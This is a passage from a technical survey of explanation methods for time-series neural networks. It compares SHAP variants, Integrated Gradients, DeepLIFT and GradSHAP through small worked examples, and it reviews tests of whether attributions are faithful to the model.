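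They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional values ranked more of the true genes near the top. In a test on loan applications, they moved each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. No other ranking could have done better, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change from moving that feature to its average. Even without that test, the argument holds that a clinician who wants to know whether the network relied on lactate should prefer marginal filling, provided that the spliced records do not distort the answer too badly.

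Conditional filling is also harder to do. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the required distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* found the results highly sensitive to sparse data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but estimated them as if the inputs were independent, which amounts to marginal filling. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name SHAP alone which kind of value a heatmap shows.

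Fixed baselines remain common for time series because they need only one model run per mask, but zero is a risky choice. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) trained a classifier called ROCKET on 49 two-class datasets. On 42 of them, it assigned a series of zeros to one class with more than 95% confidence. They recommend a background whose predicted probability is close to 0.5, so that the scores explain what moved the prediction away from the decision boundary. This gives the scores a clear meaning, although a prediction of 0.5 can also come from strong evidence on both sides.

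*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generates a realistic replacement instead. Its players include the named parts of a heartbeat, such as the sharp spike of the QRS complex, and the patient's age and sex. When a part is absent, the method draws new values for properties such as its level and trend, then generates a matching stretch of signal that joins smoothly to its surroundings. By default, the new values do not depend on the other parts, so the replacement can look realistic and still be marginal. The result also depends on the quality of the generator, and the paper's own checks found that its uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated.

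### Choosing the players

The mortality example, with 48 hours and 32 variables, allows very different sets of players.

| Each player is | Number of players | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| A cell | 1,536 | One variable at one hour |
| A time step | 48 | All variables at one hour |
| A variable | 32 | One variable over the whole stay |
| A six-hour window of one variable | 256 | One variable over six hours |
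| A six-hour window of all variables | 8 | Everything recorded in six hours |

Only the last choice has few enough players for an exact calculation, which takes 256 model runs. Changing the players can also change how much credit a variable gets. Suppose an alarm model returns min(1, h₁ + h₂ + b), where h₁ and h₂ are two heart-rate readings, b is a blood-pressure reading, and all three equal 1. With cells as players, each reading gets ⅓, so heart rate gets ⅔ in total. With variables as players, heart rate and blood pressure get ½ each. Both results are exact, but the first gives heart rate more credit because the monitor recorded it more often.

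A method that scores cells and sums the scores by variable therefore estimates something different from a method that treats each variable as a player. *ShaTS* (2025), designed for industrial sensors, takes the second approach. It computes 44 values, one for each sensor or actuator, regardless of the window's length.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks by replacing variables, time steps or cells throughout the sequence with training averages. To reduce the number of model runs, it splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and treats the older part as a single player if its score is small. For cell scores, it considers individually only the cells where an important variable and an important time step intersect, and groups the rest.

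On a model that detects bank-account fraud, pruning shortened flagged sequences to about 10% of their original length. The client's age received a high score, and a later audit found more false alarms among older clients. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object that TimeSHAP assumes the oldest steps matter least. The objection is only partly fair, because TimeSHAP tests the older steps before merging them. However, the test uses a combined score, so two important early events with opposite effects could cancel out and be merged with the rest.

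WindowSHAP treats each window of each variable as a player and divides the window's score equally among its time steps. The windows can be fixed, sliding, or adapted to the scores. The adaptive version starts with the whole series as one window and keeps halving any window whose score exceeds a threshold. As with TimeSHAP's pruning, opposite effects inside a window can cancel out and stop the halving too early.

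The sliding version has only two players per variable at each position: the window and everything outside it. TSHAP applies the same idea to a single variable, where the exact Shapley value is simple:

score of window = ½ · { [F(x) − F(window hidden)] + [F(only window kept) − F(x′)] }

The window's score is the average of its occlusion score and the effect of adding it to an empty series. This correctly gives each reading 0.5 in model A and 6 in model B. But with ten interchangeable readings and a window of one reading, each reading scores 0.5 and the total is 5, although the output changed by only 1. The calculation is exact at each window position, but each position is a separate game, so the scores need not add up to the change in output. As with occlusion, sliding windows also spread credit to irrelevant neighbouring readings, so Le Nguyen and Ifrim offer a second version that merges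 adjacent relevant windows into one region before scoring it.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups variables that depend on one another, cuts each group's timeline where the distribution of its values shifts, and treats each resulting block as a player. On electricity-transformer data, this reduced 896 cells to about 24 players on average.

In GroupSegment-SHAP, grouping the variables seems to matter more than choosing where to cut the series. Kim and Park's own test on the transformer data hides the highest-scoring cells and measures how much the prediction worsens. The full method scored 25.9. Replacing its cuts with the same number of fixed windows reduced the score to 23.3, while removing the variable groups reduced it to 18.2. The method also did best on artificial data, but that data contained exactly the kind of blocks it looks for, and Kim and Park acknowledge that this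 may have favoured it. When Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues placed the signal in two individual variables for a few hours each, GroupSegment-SHAP did not rank those two highest.

TempShap scores single cells again, with a separate score for each cell at every step of the forecast. Each model run produces the whole forecast, so the same runs can be used to score every step. The scores can show, for example, that yesterday's temperature matters for the next three hours but little after that. Unlike the other methods here, TempShap explains the forecast's squared error instead of the forecast itself. A positive score means that keeping the cell made the forecast more accurate, so the scores can't be calculated until the true values are known.

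Its tests include a version of model A's problem with real noise. When two variables were almost identical copies of the signal that determined the outcome, hiding cells one at a time attributed to the pair about 50% of its joint value, while the Shapley estimate attributed 104% ± 8. When the two variables were only weakly correlated, the methods did not differ clearly.

### What affects the quality of SHAP explanations

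Papadeas and colleagues' comparison of segmentation methods is the broadest test of these choices for time-series classification. They used Shapley Value Sampling with segments as players, on series of 150 to 4,767 steps that recorded gestures, eye movements, a gym exercise and the brightness of stars. One of the four classifiers, ResNet, was a deep neural network. The others were a random forest, MiniRocket, which feeds the results of many small filters into a linear model, and QUANT, which feeds summaries of intervals into decision trees. They replaced each absent segment with either zeros or values from the average training series.

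They assessed the explanations in two ways. InterpretTime substitutes artificial values for the readings with the highest positive scores and measures how far the predicted probability falls. AUC Difference replaces high-scoring readings with those from the average series of an opposing class, then does the reverse, inserting the original readings into that average series.

The segmentation method and the background made little difference for most combinations of dataset and classifier, which supports using equal segments as a default. The conclusion that the number of segments matters more is harder to assess, because the charts break the results down by segmentation method and background, not by number of segments.

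The exceptions were MiniRocket on two of the movement datasets and ResNet on the star data. On the star data, three segmentation methods produced very uneven pieces and scored worse than the others when the test filled in random noise, but better when it filled in the overall average. With MiniRocket on the gun-drawing gestures, the average background did better on AUC Difference and the zero background did better on InterpretTime. Papadeas and colleagues suspect the disagreement comes from InterpretTime, which is meant for models trained on noisy data. They had left out that training step because it made the other kinds of classifier less accurate. In preliminary tests, a background of several real series gave slightly better explanations but took much more computation.

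Readings in a long segment can outrank more important ones in a short segment unless each segment's score is divided by its length. This correction helped most where the segments were uneven. It changed almost nothing for equal segments, because dividing every score by the same number does not change their ranking. Papadeas and colleagues present the correction as new, but WindowSHAP had included it in 2022.

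## How do Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradSHAP work?

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradSHAP build their scores from backward passes, each of which covers every cell at once, whereas KernelSHAP needs many model runs. A derivative describes the model only very close to the input, and all three methods are designed to correct this weakness.

### The gradient and gradient × input

The simplest gradient method uses the derivative as the score. If the derivative for lactate at hour 40 is 0.05, a small rise in that reading raises the predicted risk by 0.05 per unit. The score therefore depends on the unit. Converting lactate from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre multiplies each reading by about nine, which divides the score by about nine.

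Multiplying each derivative by the reading removes this dependence:

score of cell i = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, gradient × input gives each cell's exact contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The method uses that baseline whether or not the user has chosen it, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

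Gradient × input fails on both small models. Model A returns min(1, x₁ + x₂), and at the input (1, 1) the sum is already 2. The model is saturated at this input, so a small change in either reading leaves the output at 1, and both derivatives and both scores are 0. Occlusion also gave both readings a score of 0, but it did so because the readings are redundant. At the input (2, 0), occlusion would correctly give the first reading a score of 1, while gradient × input would still give it 0.

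Model B returns x₁² · x₂. At (2, 3), the output is 12 and the derivatives are 2x₁x₂ = 12 and x₁² = 4. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives scores of 24 and 12, which total 36. This is three times the output because x₁² · x₂ is a product of three factors, x₁ · x₁ · x₂, and gradient × input assigns the whole output to each factor.

Thresholds cause another problem. Most networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU that responds only to the part of a reading above 10. A reading just below 10 gets a score of 0, while one just above 10 gets a score slightly above 10, even though the unit's output is still close to 0. Two almost identical patients could therefore get very different heatmaps. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise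 added, reduces these jumps but still describes the model's behaviour only near the input.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the derivative over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of cell i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and all cells change together. In the mortality example, at α = 0.25 each of the 1,536 cells is a quarter of the way from its baseline value to the patient's reading.

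For model A, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). Each derivative is 1 until α reaches ½, where the two readings sum to 1, and 0 after that. Each derivative therefore averages 0.5 along the path. Each reading changes by 1, so each scores 0.5.

For model B, the path passes through (2α, 3α):

- The derivative for the first reading is 2 · 2α · 3α = 12α². Its average is 4, and the reading travels 2, so it scores 8.
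- The derivative for the second reading is (2α)² = 4α². Its average is 4/3, and the reading travels 3, so it scores 4.

The scores total 12, as completeness requires. IG gives each of the three factors an equal third of the output, and the first reading supplies two of them. The Shapley value, which takes no account of the squaring, gave 6 and 6. (The two methods agree on some functions, including products in which every reading appears only once.)

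Completeness follows from basic calculus. As α increases, each cell contributes to the output's rate of change by its derivative times the difference between its input and baseline values. Integrating the sum of these contributions from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Integrating each cell's contribution separately gives its IG score, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

The same argument works for any smooth enough path, so paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness. For example, changing model B's first reading completely and then its second gives scores of 0 and 12. The Shapley value averages the scores from this order and the reverse order. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Economists already knew this division as the Aumann–Shapley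 rule, published in 1974 for sharing a project's cost among its users.

Some variants of Integrated Gradients use other paths. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists versions that start from a blurred input or choose points where the gradient is low, as well as one for temporal data. Jang and colleagues object that the straight path passes through unrealistic series, and they developed TIMING to address this.

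IG also needs a model whose output changes continuously. Mei and Lin (2026) note in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* that bank risk models often sort balances and other quantities into buckets. The derivative is zero within a bucket and undefined at its edge. If a hospital model sorted lactate into buckets, IG would give lactate no credit even when crossing an edge doubled the predicted risk.

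### How many steps are enough

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points on the path:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · sum over k = 1 to m of ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, this is gradient × input. For larger m, completeness provides a check, because exact scores would add up to F(x) − F(x′). The difference between the scores' total and that value is the completeness gap. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise increasing m if the gap is larger.

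The placement of the points matters as well as their number. The formula above uses the far end of each of the m intervals. In their own tests of IG, Shrikumar and colleagues used the midpoints. For model B, where the correct total is 12, the two choices give:

| Steps | Total using far ends | Total using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 18.67 | 11.67 |
| 10 | 13.86 | 11.97 |
| 50 | 12.36 | 12.00 |

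Midpoints bring the total within 5% after three steps, while far ends need 31.

The number of steps also varies greatly between models. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer for a weather model that takes about 4.8 million input values and forecasts the next state of the atmosphere from the previous two. On the 50 predictions with the largest errors, attributions computed with four steps accounted for a median of 96% of the change from the baseline output. The gap still exceeded 5% for some predictions, so they recommend eight steps for users with a graphics processor.

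Because the gap measures only the error in the total, a small gap does not prove that the individual scores are right, nor does a large one prove that the ranking is wrong. With one step, model B's total is three times too large, but the first reading already correctly scores twice as much as the second. Lucatelli and colleagues therefore also checked whether doubling the number of steps changed the heatmap. In one temperature forecast during Hurricane Laura, going from 4 steps to 64 only swapped two variables in the list of the ten most important.

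### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT is designed to handle saturation without following a path. It runs the model once on the baseline and once on the input, and records every unit's activation in both runs. It then works backwards through the network, attributing each unit's change in activation to the changes in the units that feed it.

The working quantity is the multiplier, the contribution of a change divided by the size of that change. It plays the part of a derivative over a finite distance. Two rules supply most multipliers:

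- Where a unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights, each multiplier is the weight.
- Where a unit applies a curve such as a ReLU to a single input, the multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. This is the rescale rule. When the input has hardly changed, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by almost zero.

DeepLIFT combines multipliers by a chain rule, multiplying them along each path from an input cell to the output and adding the products. The cell's score is this sum times the difference between the cell's value and its baseline.

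We can write model A as a small network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's input, 1 − x₁ − x₂, moves from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, a change of −2. Its output moves from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each reading to the model's output is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each reading moves by 1, so it scores 0.5. An ordinary backward pass gives both readings a gradient of 0, because the ReLU's derivative at −1 is 0.

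DeepLIFT's answer matches IG's here because the change in a curve's output divided by the change in its input is the curve's average slope between the two points, which is what IG measures. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's rescale rule is equivalent to applying IG at each layer separately. In the experiments in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to IG.

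The rescale rule shares a limitation with IG. When a model returns the smaller of two readings, both methods assign all the credit to that reading. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced another rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative influences on a unit. It measures the effect of each with and without the other and averages the two results, much like a two-player Shapley value. With this rule, the two readings share the credit equally.

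Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, using a network trained to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient × input, IG and the rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. RevealCancel corrected this when applied to the network's final, fully connected layer, but added noise when applied to every layer. Time-series users can rarely use RevealCancel, since Captum supports only the rescale rule. Ismail and colleagues used Captum for their benchmark, so their DeepLIFT results presumably apply only to that rule.

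The scores also depend on which of the model's outputs is being explained. A classifier usually computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero, where the probability is 0.5. With readings of 50 and 0, the probability is almost 1 and the first reading scores 0.5. With readings of 100 and 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each reading scores 0.25, so the first reading's score has halved even though the reading itself has doubled.

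Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the log-odds. This makes patients easier to compare, but the total is harder to interpret. For the patient whose risk is 0.7 against a baseline of 0.1, the scores would add up to about 3.04 in log-odds instead of 0.6 in probability.

### One function, two explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes its output and not only on what the output is. Their example uses two networks:

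P(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two agree on every input. At (3, 1) both return 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both return 0. The scores for the two readings are:

| Method | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

In network P, the outer ReLU's input moves from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. In network Q, the first inner ReLU's input moves from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both move from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The first reading moves by 3, so its score is 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2.

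The error comes from the outer ReLU. Along the straight path, its input first drops below zero and becomes positive only at the halfway point, so the ReLU is active for only the second half of the path. DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints and treats the ReLU as active along the whole path. More generally, multiplying the average slopes of successive layers does not give the average slope of the whole network.

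Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions. IG satisfies this requirement because a function's derivatives do not depend on how a network computes the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy it, while DeepLIFT does not. If an engineer rewrites a network in an equivalent form, for example to make it run faster, DeepLIFT's heatmaps could change even though every prediction stays the same.

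According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepLIFT and IG coincide when the network has only linear layers and increasing functions of one input, and the input is very close to the baseline. Networks P and Q meet the condition on layers, so distance from the baseline is enough to make the two methods disagree. Real patients are also usually some distance from the average.

### Gates and attention

DeepLIFT's two basic rules cover weighted sums and curves with one input. Recurrent networks with gates also multiply signals together. An LSTM updates its memory roughly as follows:

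new memory = forget gate · old memory + input gate · new content

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current readings and its hidden state, so both factors in each product depend on the patient's record. Shrikumar and colleagues expected DeepLIFT to be useful for recurrent networks because the activations in these networks often saturate, but they left open how to apply it.

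DeepLIFT can use the ordinary derivative at each product, but this repeats the overcounting in model B, since each factor can be credited with the whole product. Users may not notice when this happens in Captum, whose DeepLIFT replaces the derivative only for a small set of nonlinear functions and uses the ordinary gradient for every other operation.

Another option is to treat the gates as fixed weights, as *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) does for text models. All the credit then goes to the content. Suppose the old memory is 1 in both the baseline and actual runs, but a high lactate reading raises the forget gate from 0.2 to 0.8. The product of the gate and the memory rises by 0.6. The memory scores 0 because it has not changed, and lactate gets no credit for preserving it. The attributions therefore leave out the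 0.6 increase, which violates completeness.

One could instead divide each product's change between its two factors by multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's two values. This preserves completeness, but the result depends on how the multiplications are grouped. If a network computes model B as (x₁ · x₁) · x₂, x₁ and x₂ each score 6. If it computes x₁ · (x₁ · x₂), they score 9 and 3. IG gives 8 and 4 in both cases. It needs no special rule for products because a product has a derivative at every point on the path.

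*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that DeepLIFT diverged from IG on LSTMs and failed to give meaningful results. That finding applies to one set of rules, and a better treatment of the gates might improve the results. Still, a DeepLIFT heatmap for an LSTM is hard to interpret unless whoever produced it explains how they handled the gates.

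Attention in a Transformer also relies on multiplication. The network compares two time steps by multiplying their representations, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and multiplies each step's content by its weight. Raising one weight lowers the others, so each weight depends on more than one input. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), which applies DeepLIFT to the language model BERT, notes that these inner products complicate the use of a method defined for feed-forward networks.

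Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, found that DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in three of nine combinations of model and task, all of which involved models with attention. They suspect that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer design conflicts with the way attention shifts weight to other time steps when one changes. Some newer methods adjust the gradients themselves. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes one, LibraGrad, which rebalances gradient flow in Transformers and works with any gradient-based method.

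### GradSHAP

Both IG and DeepLIFT multiply by the distance from the baseline, so a reading equal to its baseline value always scores 0. If the baseline is the average patient, an average blood pressure scores 0 even if it distinguishes this patient from others at greater risk. Using several real patients as baselines avoids this.

GradSHAP does so by random sampling. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from a set of reference series.
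2. Draw α at random between 0 and 1, and compute the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Multiply each derivative by that cell's distance from its baseline value.

The attribution is the average over all draws. Captum can also add random noise to the input before each draw. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the version without noise as expected gradients, for use during training, where penalizing unwanted attributions requires computing them repeatedly. The documentation for *Expected Gradients* in innsight, an R package, treats GradSHAP and expected gradients as synonyms.

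With a single fixed baseline and no noise, α is the only random quantity in GradSHAP. The average of a function at uniformly random values of α is its integral from 0 to 1, so GradSHAP estimates the same quantity that IG approximates with evenly spaced steps. For model B with a zero baseline, one draw gives scores of 24α² and 12α², which are 6 and 3 at α = 0.5. Since the average of α² is ⅓, the average scores approach 8 and 4 over many draws. For model A, each draw gives either 1 and 1 or 0 and 0 with equal probability, so the average scores approach 0.5 and 0.5, though the average of only a few draws can be far from that.

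When there are several baselines, GradSHAP estimates the average of their IG scores. Suppose model B has two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (2, 0). The first baseline gives the two readings scores of 8 and 4. The second baseline differs from the input only in the second reading, so the scores are 0 and 12. The averages are 4 and 8, so the second reading now ranks above the first because the input is compared with both baselines instead of only (0, 0).

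GradSHAP also changes what the scores add up to. Without noise, their total is, apart from sampling error, the model's output for the patient minus its average output for the baselines. Mei and Lin, who want to explain why a bank's forecast changed between two runs, point out that a broad set of baselines no longer explains that particular change. Similarly, a clinician comparing a patient with yesterday's record should use that record as the only baseline.

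Adding noise changes the total again, because the scores then explain the average output for noisy copies of the input. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both of model B's readings makes that average 12.75 instead of 12.

### What the name SHAP assumes

According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, GradSHAP approximates SHAP values under the assumptions that the input features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the input and the baselines.

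Independence fails in almost any time series, but that matters only for someone who wants conditional Shapley values. For marginal values nothing is lost.

Linearity is the more serious assumption. GradSHAP moves all cells together along straight lines, while the Shapley value switches cells on one at a time. This has no effect in a linear model, where the slopes are the same everywhere, but it does in model B. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 6 and 6, while GradSHAP approaches 8 and 4 as it draws more samples. The two methods can also agree on a nonlinear model, as they do on model A, where both give 0.5 and 0.5. For a real network, users would have to compare the two methods on some examples to see how much they differ.

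### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP follows this scheme but uses DeepLIFT instead of IG. It computes an input's DeepLIFT scores against each of several baselines and averages them. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baselines. Captum offers the same combination under the name DeepLiftSHAP. With one baseline, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT and gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 on model A.

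Averaging over baselines doesn't remove DeepLIFT's dependence on the implementation. Network Q is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's description of DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. Its exact Shapley values at (3, 1) are 1.5 and −0.5, but DeepSHAP with a zero baseline gives 2 and −1.

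## How can one tell whether an explanation is accurate?

We can check an explanation by arithmetic when there are only two input cells, but not when the model is a trained network. We can inspect the network's weights, but they do not show which readings mattered for one patient. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, either by building data in which they know where the evidence is, or by altering the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

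A simpler test rules out explanations that have little to do with the model. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the new heatmaps with the original. If the heatmap barely changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Passing the test proves little, though, because a wrong heatmap can change too. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) includes this test among six for time series.

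### Planted signals

A researcher can plant a signal by adding a class-specific pattern to known cells of randomly generated series, then train a classifier on the result. A faithful explanation should give its highest scores to the planted cells. Ismail and colleagues built 70 such datasets, most with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They usually added 1 to the planted cells in one class and subtracted 1 from them in the other.

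Two measures compare the highest-scoring cells with the planted ones:

precision = planted cells among those selected / all cells selected

recall = planted cells among those selected / all planted cells

Suppose 48 of a record's 1,536 cells carry the pattern, and the 60 cells with the highest scores include 36 of them. Precision is 36/60, or 0.6, and recall is 36/48, or 0.75. Selecting more cells raises recall but usually lowers precision, so one varies the cut-off and measures the area under the resulting precision–recall curve.

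A random ranking gets an area roughly equal to the share of the series that the planted pattern covers, 0.03 in this example. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts that share from the area and divides the result by one minus the share, so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. An area of 0.5 becomes 0.375 if the pattern covers 20% of the series, but only 0.167 if it covers 40%.

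The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), made for such tests, also provides relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on planted steps. Its pointing game checks only whether the step with the highest score is a planted one.

A good score shows that the explanation highlights where the class information is. The explanation is faithful only if the model used that information. The usual argument is that an accurate model must rely on the pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes, but Baer warns that the data may contain an unintended shortcut. For example, if the software rescales every series to the same overall spread, a series with a strong planted pulse will vary less outside the pulse. A model could then recognise the class from the background, and a faithful heatmap would highlight cells that the test counts as wrong.

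Even without a shortcut, a model may use only part of a planted signal. Suppose the pattern raises the level for 30 steps and the classifier responds only to the two steps where the level jumps. A faithful heatmap that highlights those two steps has a recall of 0.07, while an unfaithful one that highlights the whole window has a recall of 1. Baer and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their experiments, where explanations of level shifts overlapped little with the planted windows. Low recall can therefore result from a poor explanation or from a model that uses only part of the signal.

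### Deletion and insertion curves

On real data, where the important cells aren't known in advance, researchers alter the input instead. For a deletion curve, they rank the cells by score, replace them in small batches starting with the highest-ranked, and record the model's output after each batch. With a good ranking the output falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked cells first, so a good ranking gives a large area. Both curves depend only on the order of the cells, so doubling every score would not change them.

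The deletion and insertion curves can give opposite impressions. Model A computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 1), deleting one reading leaves the output at 1, while inserting one raises it from 0 to 1. Model B computes x₁² · x₂. At the input (2, 3), deleting one reading lowers the output from 12 to 0, while inserting one leaves it at 0. Real series with many redundant readings behave like model A, so their deletion curves can stay flat through many deletions even if the ranking is perfect.

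Almost any damage to a series can disturb a network, so a falling deletion curve doesn't prove that the ranking was good. The degradation score adds a control:

degradation score = average over all batches of (output when removing the lowest-ranked cells first − output when removing the highest-ranked cells first)

When the model outputs a probability, the score lies between −1 and 1, and a random ranking should get about 0. *NVExplain* (2026) uses a similar gap for forecasting models, based on the change in the forecast rather than in a probability.

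Deletion tests differ in what they measure. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, count how many values they must replace before the predicted class changes. Kim and Park's test measures prediction error, so it needs the correct answers. Jang and colleagues object to tests that measure prediction error because the results depend on the data as well as the model. If a network relied on a misleading reading, removing that reading could improve its accuracy, and the test would penalize a faithful explanation for highlighting it.

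Measures also differ in how they treat negative scores. InterpretTime, which Papadeas and colleagues used, replaces only cells with positive scores, so if most of an explanation's scores are negative, it replaces few cells and the prediction may hardly change. AUC Difference, the other measure they used, avoids this by ranking cells by absolute score.

One can also remove a whole window around each high-scoring reading, not just the reading itself. This also removes the repeated information in neighbouring readings, but Löffler and colleagues warn that it favours explainers that themselves work with windows.

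### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single point on these curves, often after selecting the top 10% or 20% of cells:

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without the top cells)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the top cells kept)

If a patient's predicted risk is 0.7 and removing the top cells lowers it to 0.3, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.4. If keeping only the top cells gives a risk of 0.65, sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better, so the name "sufficiency" is easy to misread.

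High comprehensiveness suggests that the model needed at least one of the selected cells, and low sufficiency suggests that those cells were enough. Even a perfect explanation may not be able to achieve both. If it selects one reading, both measures are 0 in model A, because either reading alone is enough. Both are 12 in model B, because that model needs both readings.

Sufficiency can also be negative. In tests by Jang and colleagues on the mortality data, one explainer averaged −0.084, meaning the model was more confident with only the selected cells than with the full record. An explainer can get a negative score by leaving out evidence against the prediction. Such a selection is useful for finding supporting evidence, but it does not show everything the model took into account.

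### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. If attributions are contributions to the output, the scores of any set of cells should add up to the change from removing that set. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

infidelity = average over the removed sets S of [ sum of the scores in S − (F(x) − F(x without S)) ]²

Lower values indicate a more accurate explanation. In its general form, the measure also covers other changes to the input, such as small random noise, with scores expressed per unit of input. Captum implements it.

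For Model A, the measured accuracy of an explanation depends heavily on which sets of readings one removes. IG and the Shapley value both assign 0.5 to each of its two readings, while occlusion assigns 0 to each.

| Readings removed | Actual fall in output | Fall implied by 0.5 and 0.5 | Fall implied by 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

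If all three removals count equally, infidelity is 0.17 for IG and 0.33 for occlusion. If the test removes only one reading at a time, it is 0.25 for IG and 0 for occlusion, a perfect result even though occlusion gives no credit to any reading. With all three removals, scores of ⅓ and ⅓ minimize infidelity but violate completeness. Low infidelity therefore shows that the scores predict the effects of the particular changes in the test, so a reader needs to know what those changes were.

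### When the altered series look like nothing in the training data

Every test that removes cells creates off-distribution inputs, as occlusion does, so the model's output may change because the record is unusual rather than because the removed readings mattered. Researchers have tried three main remedies.

Ismail and colleagues replace the removed cells with values drawn from the random process that generated the background. This requires knowing the process, which in practice means using artificial data. They remove cells until those removed account for a fixed share of the total attribution, because cells with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores. The replacement may also leave half a planted pattern in place, an input the network never saw in training.

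These results cast doubt on deletion tests in general. In most cases, the explainers that produced the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall on the planted cells. The replacement values were realistic, so the disagreement between the two measures did not come from filling in zeros.

The second remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. It removes the top-ranked cells from every training and test series, trains a new network on the result, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on series with gaps, the gaps in the test series are no longer unlike its training data. But testing five explainers at five removal levels, with three training runs each, would require training 75 new networks.

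ROAR measures whether the removed cells held information that the remaining cells lack, which can differ from whether the original network relied on them. If an alarm depends on one of two identical readings and we delete that one, the new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy. The test would then count the deleted reading as unimportant, even though the original network relied on it. The pattern of gaps can also reveal the class, since the explainer chose the gaps from the original network's prediction.

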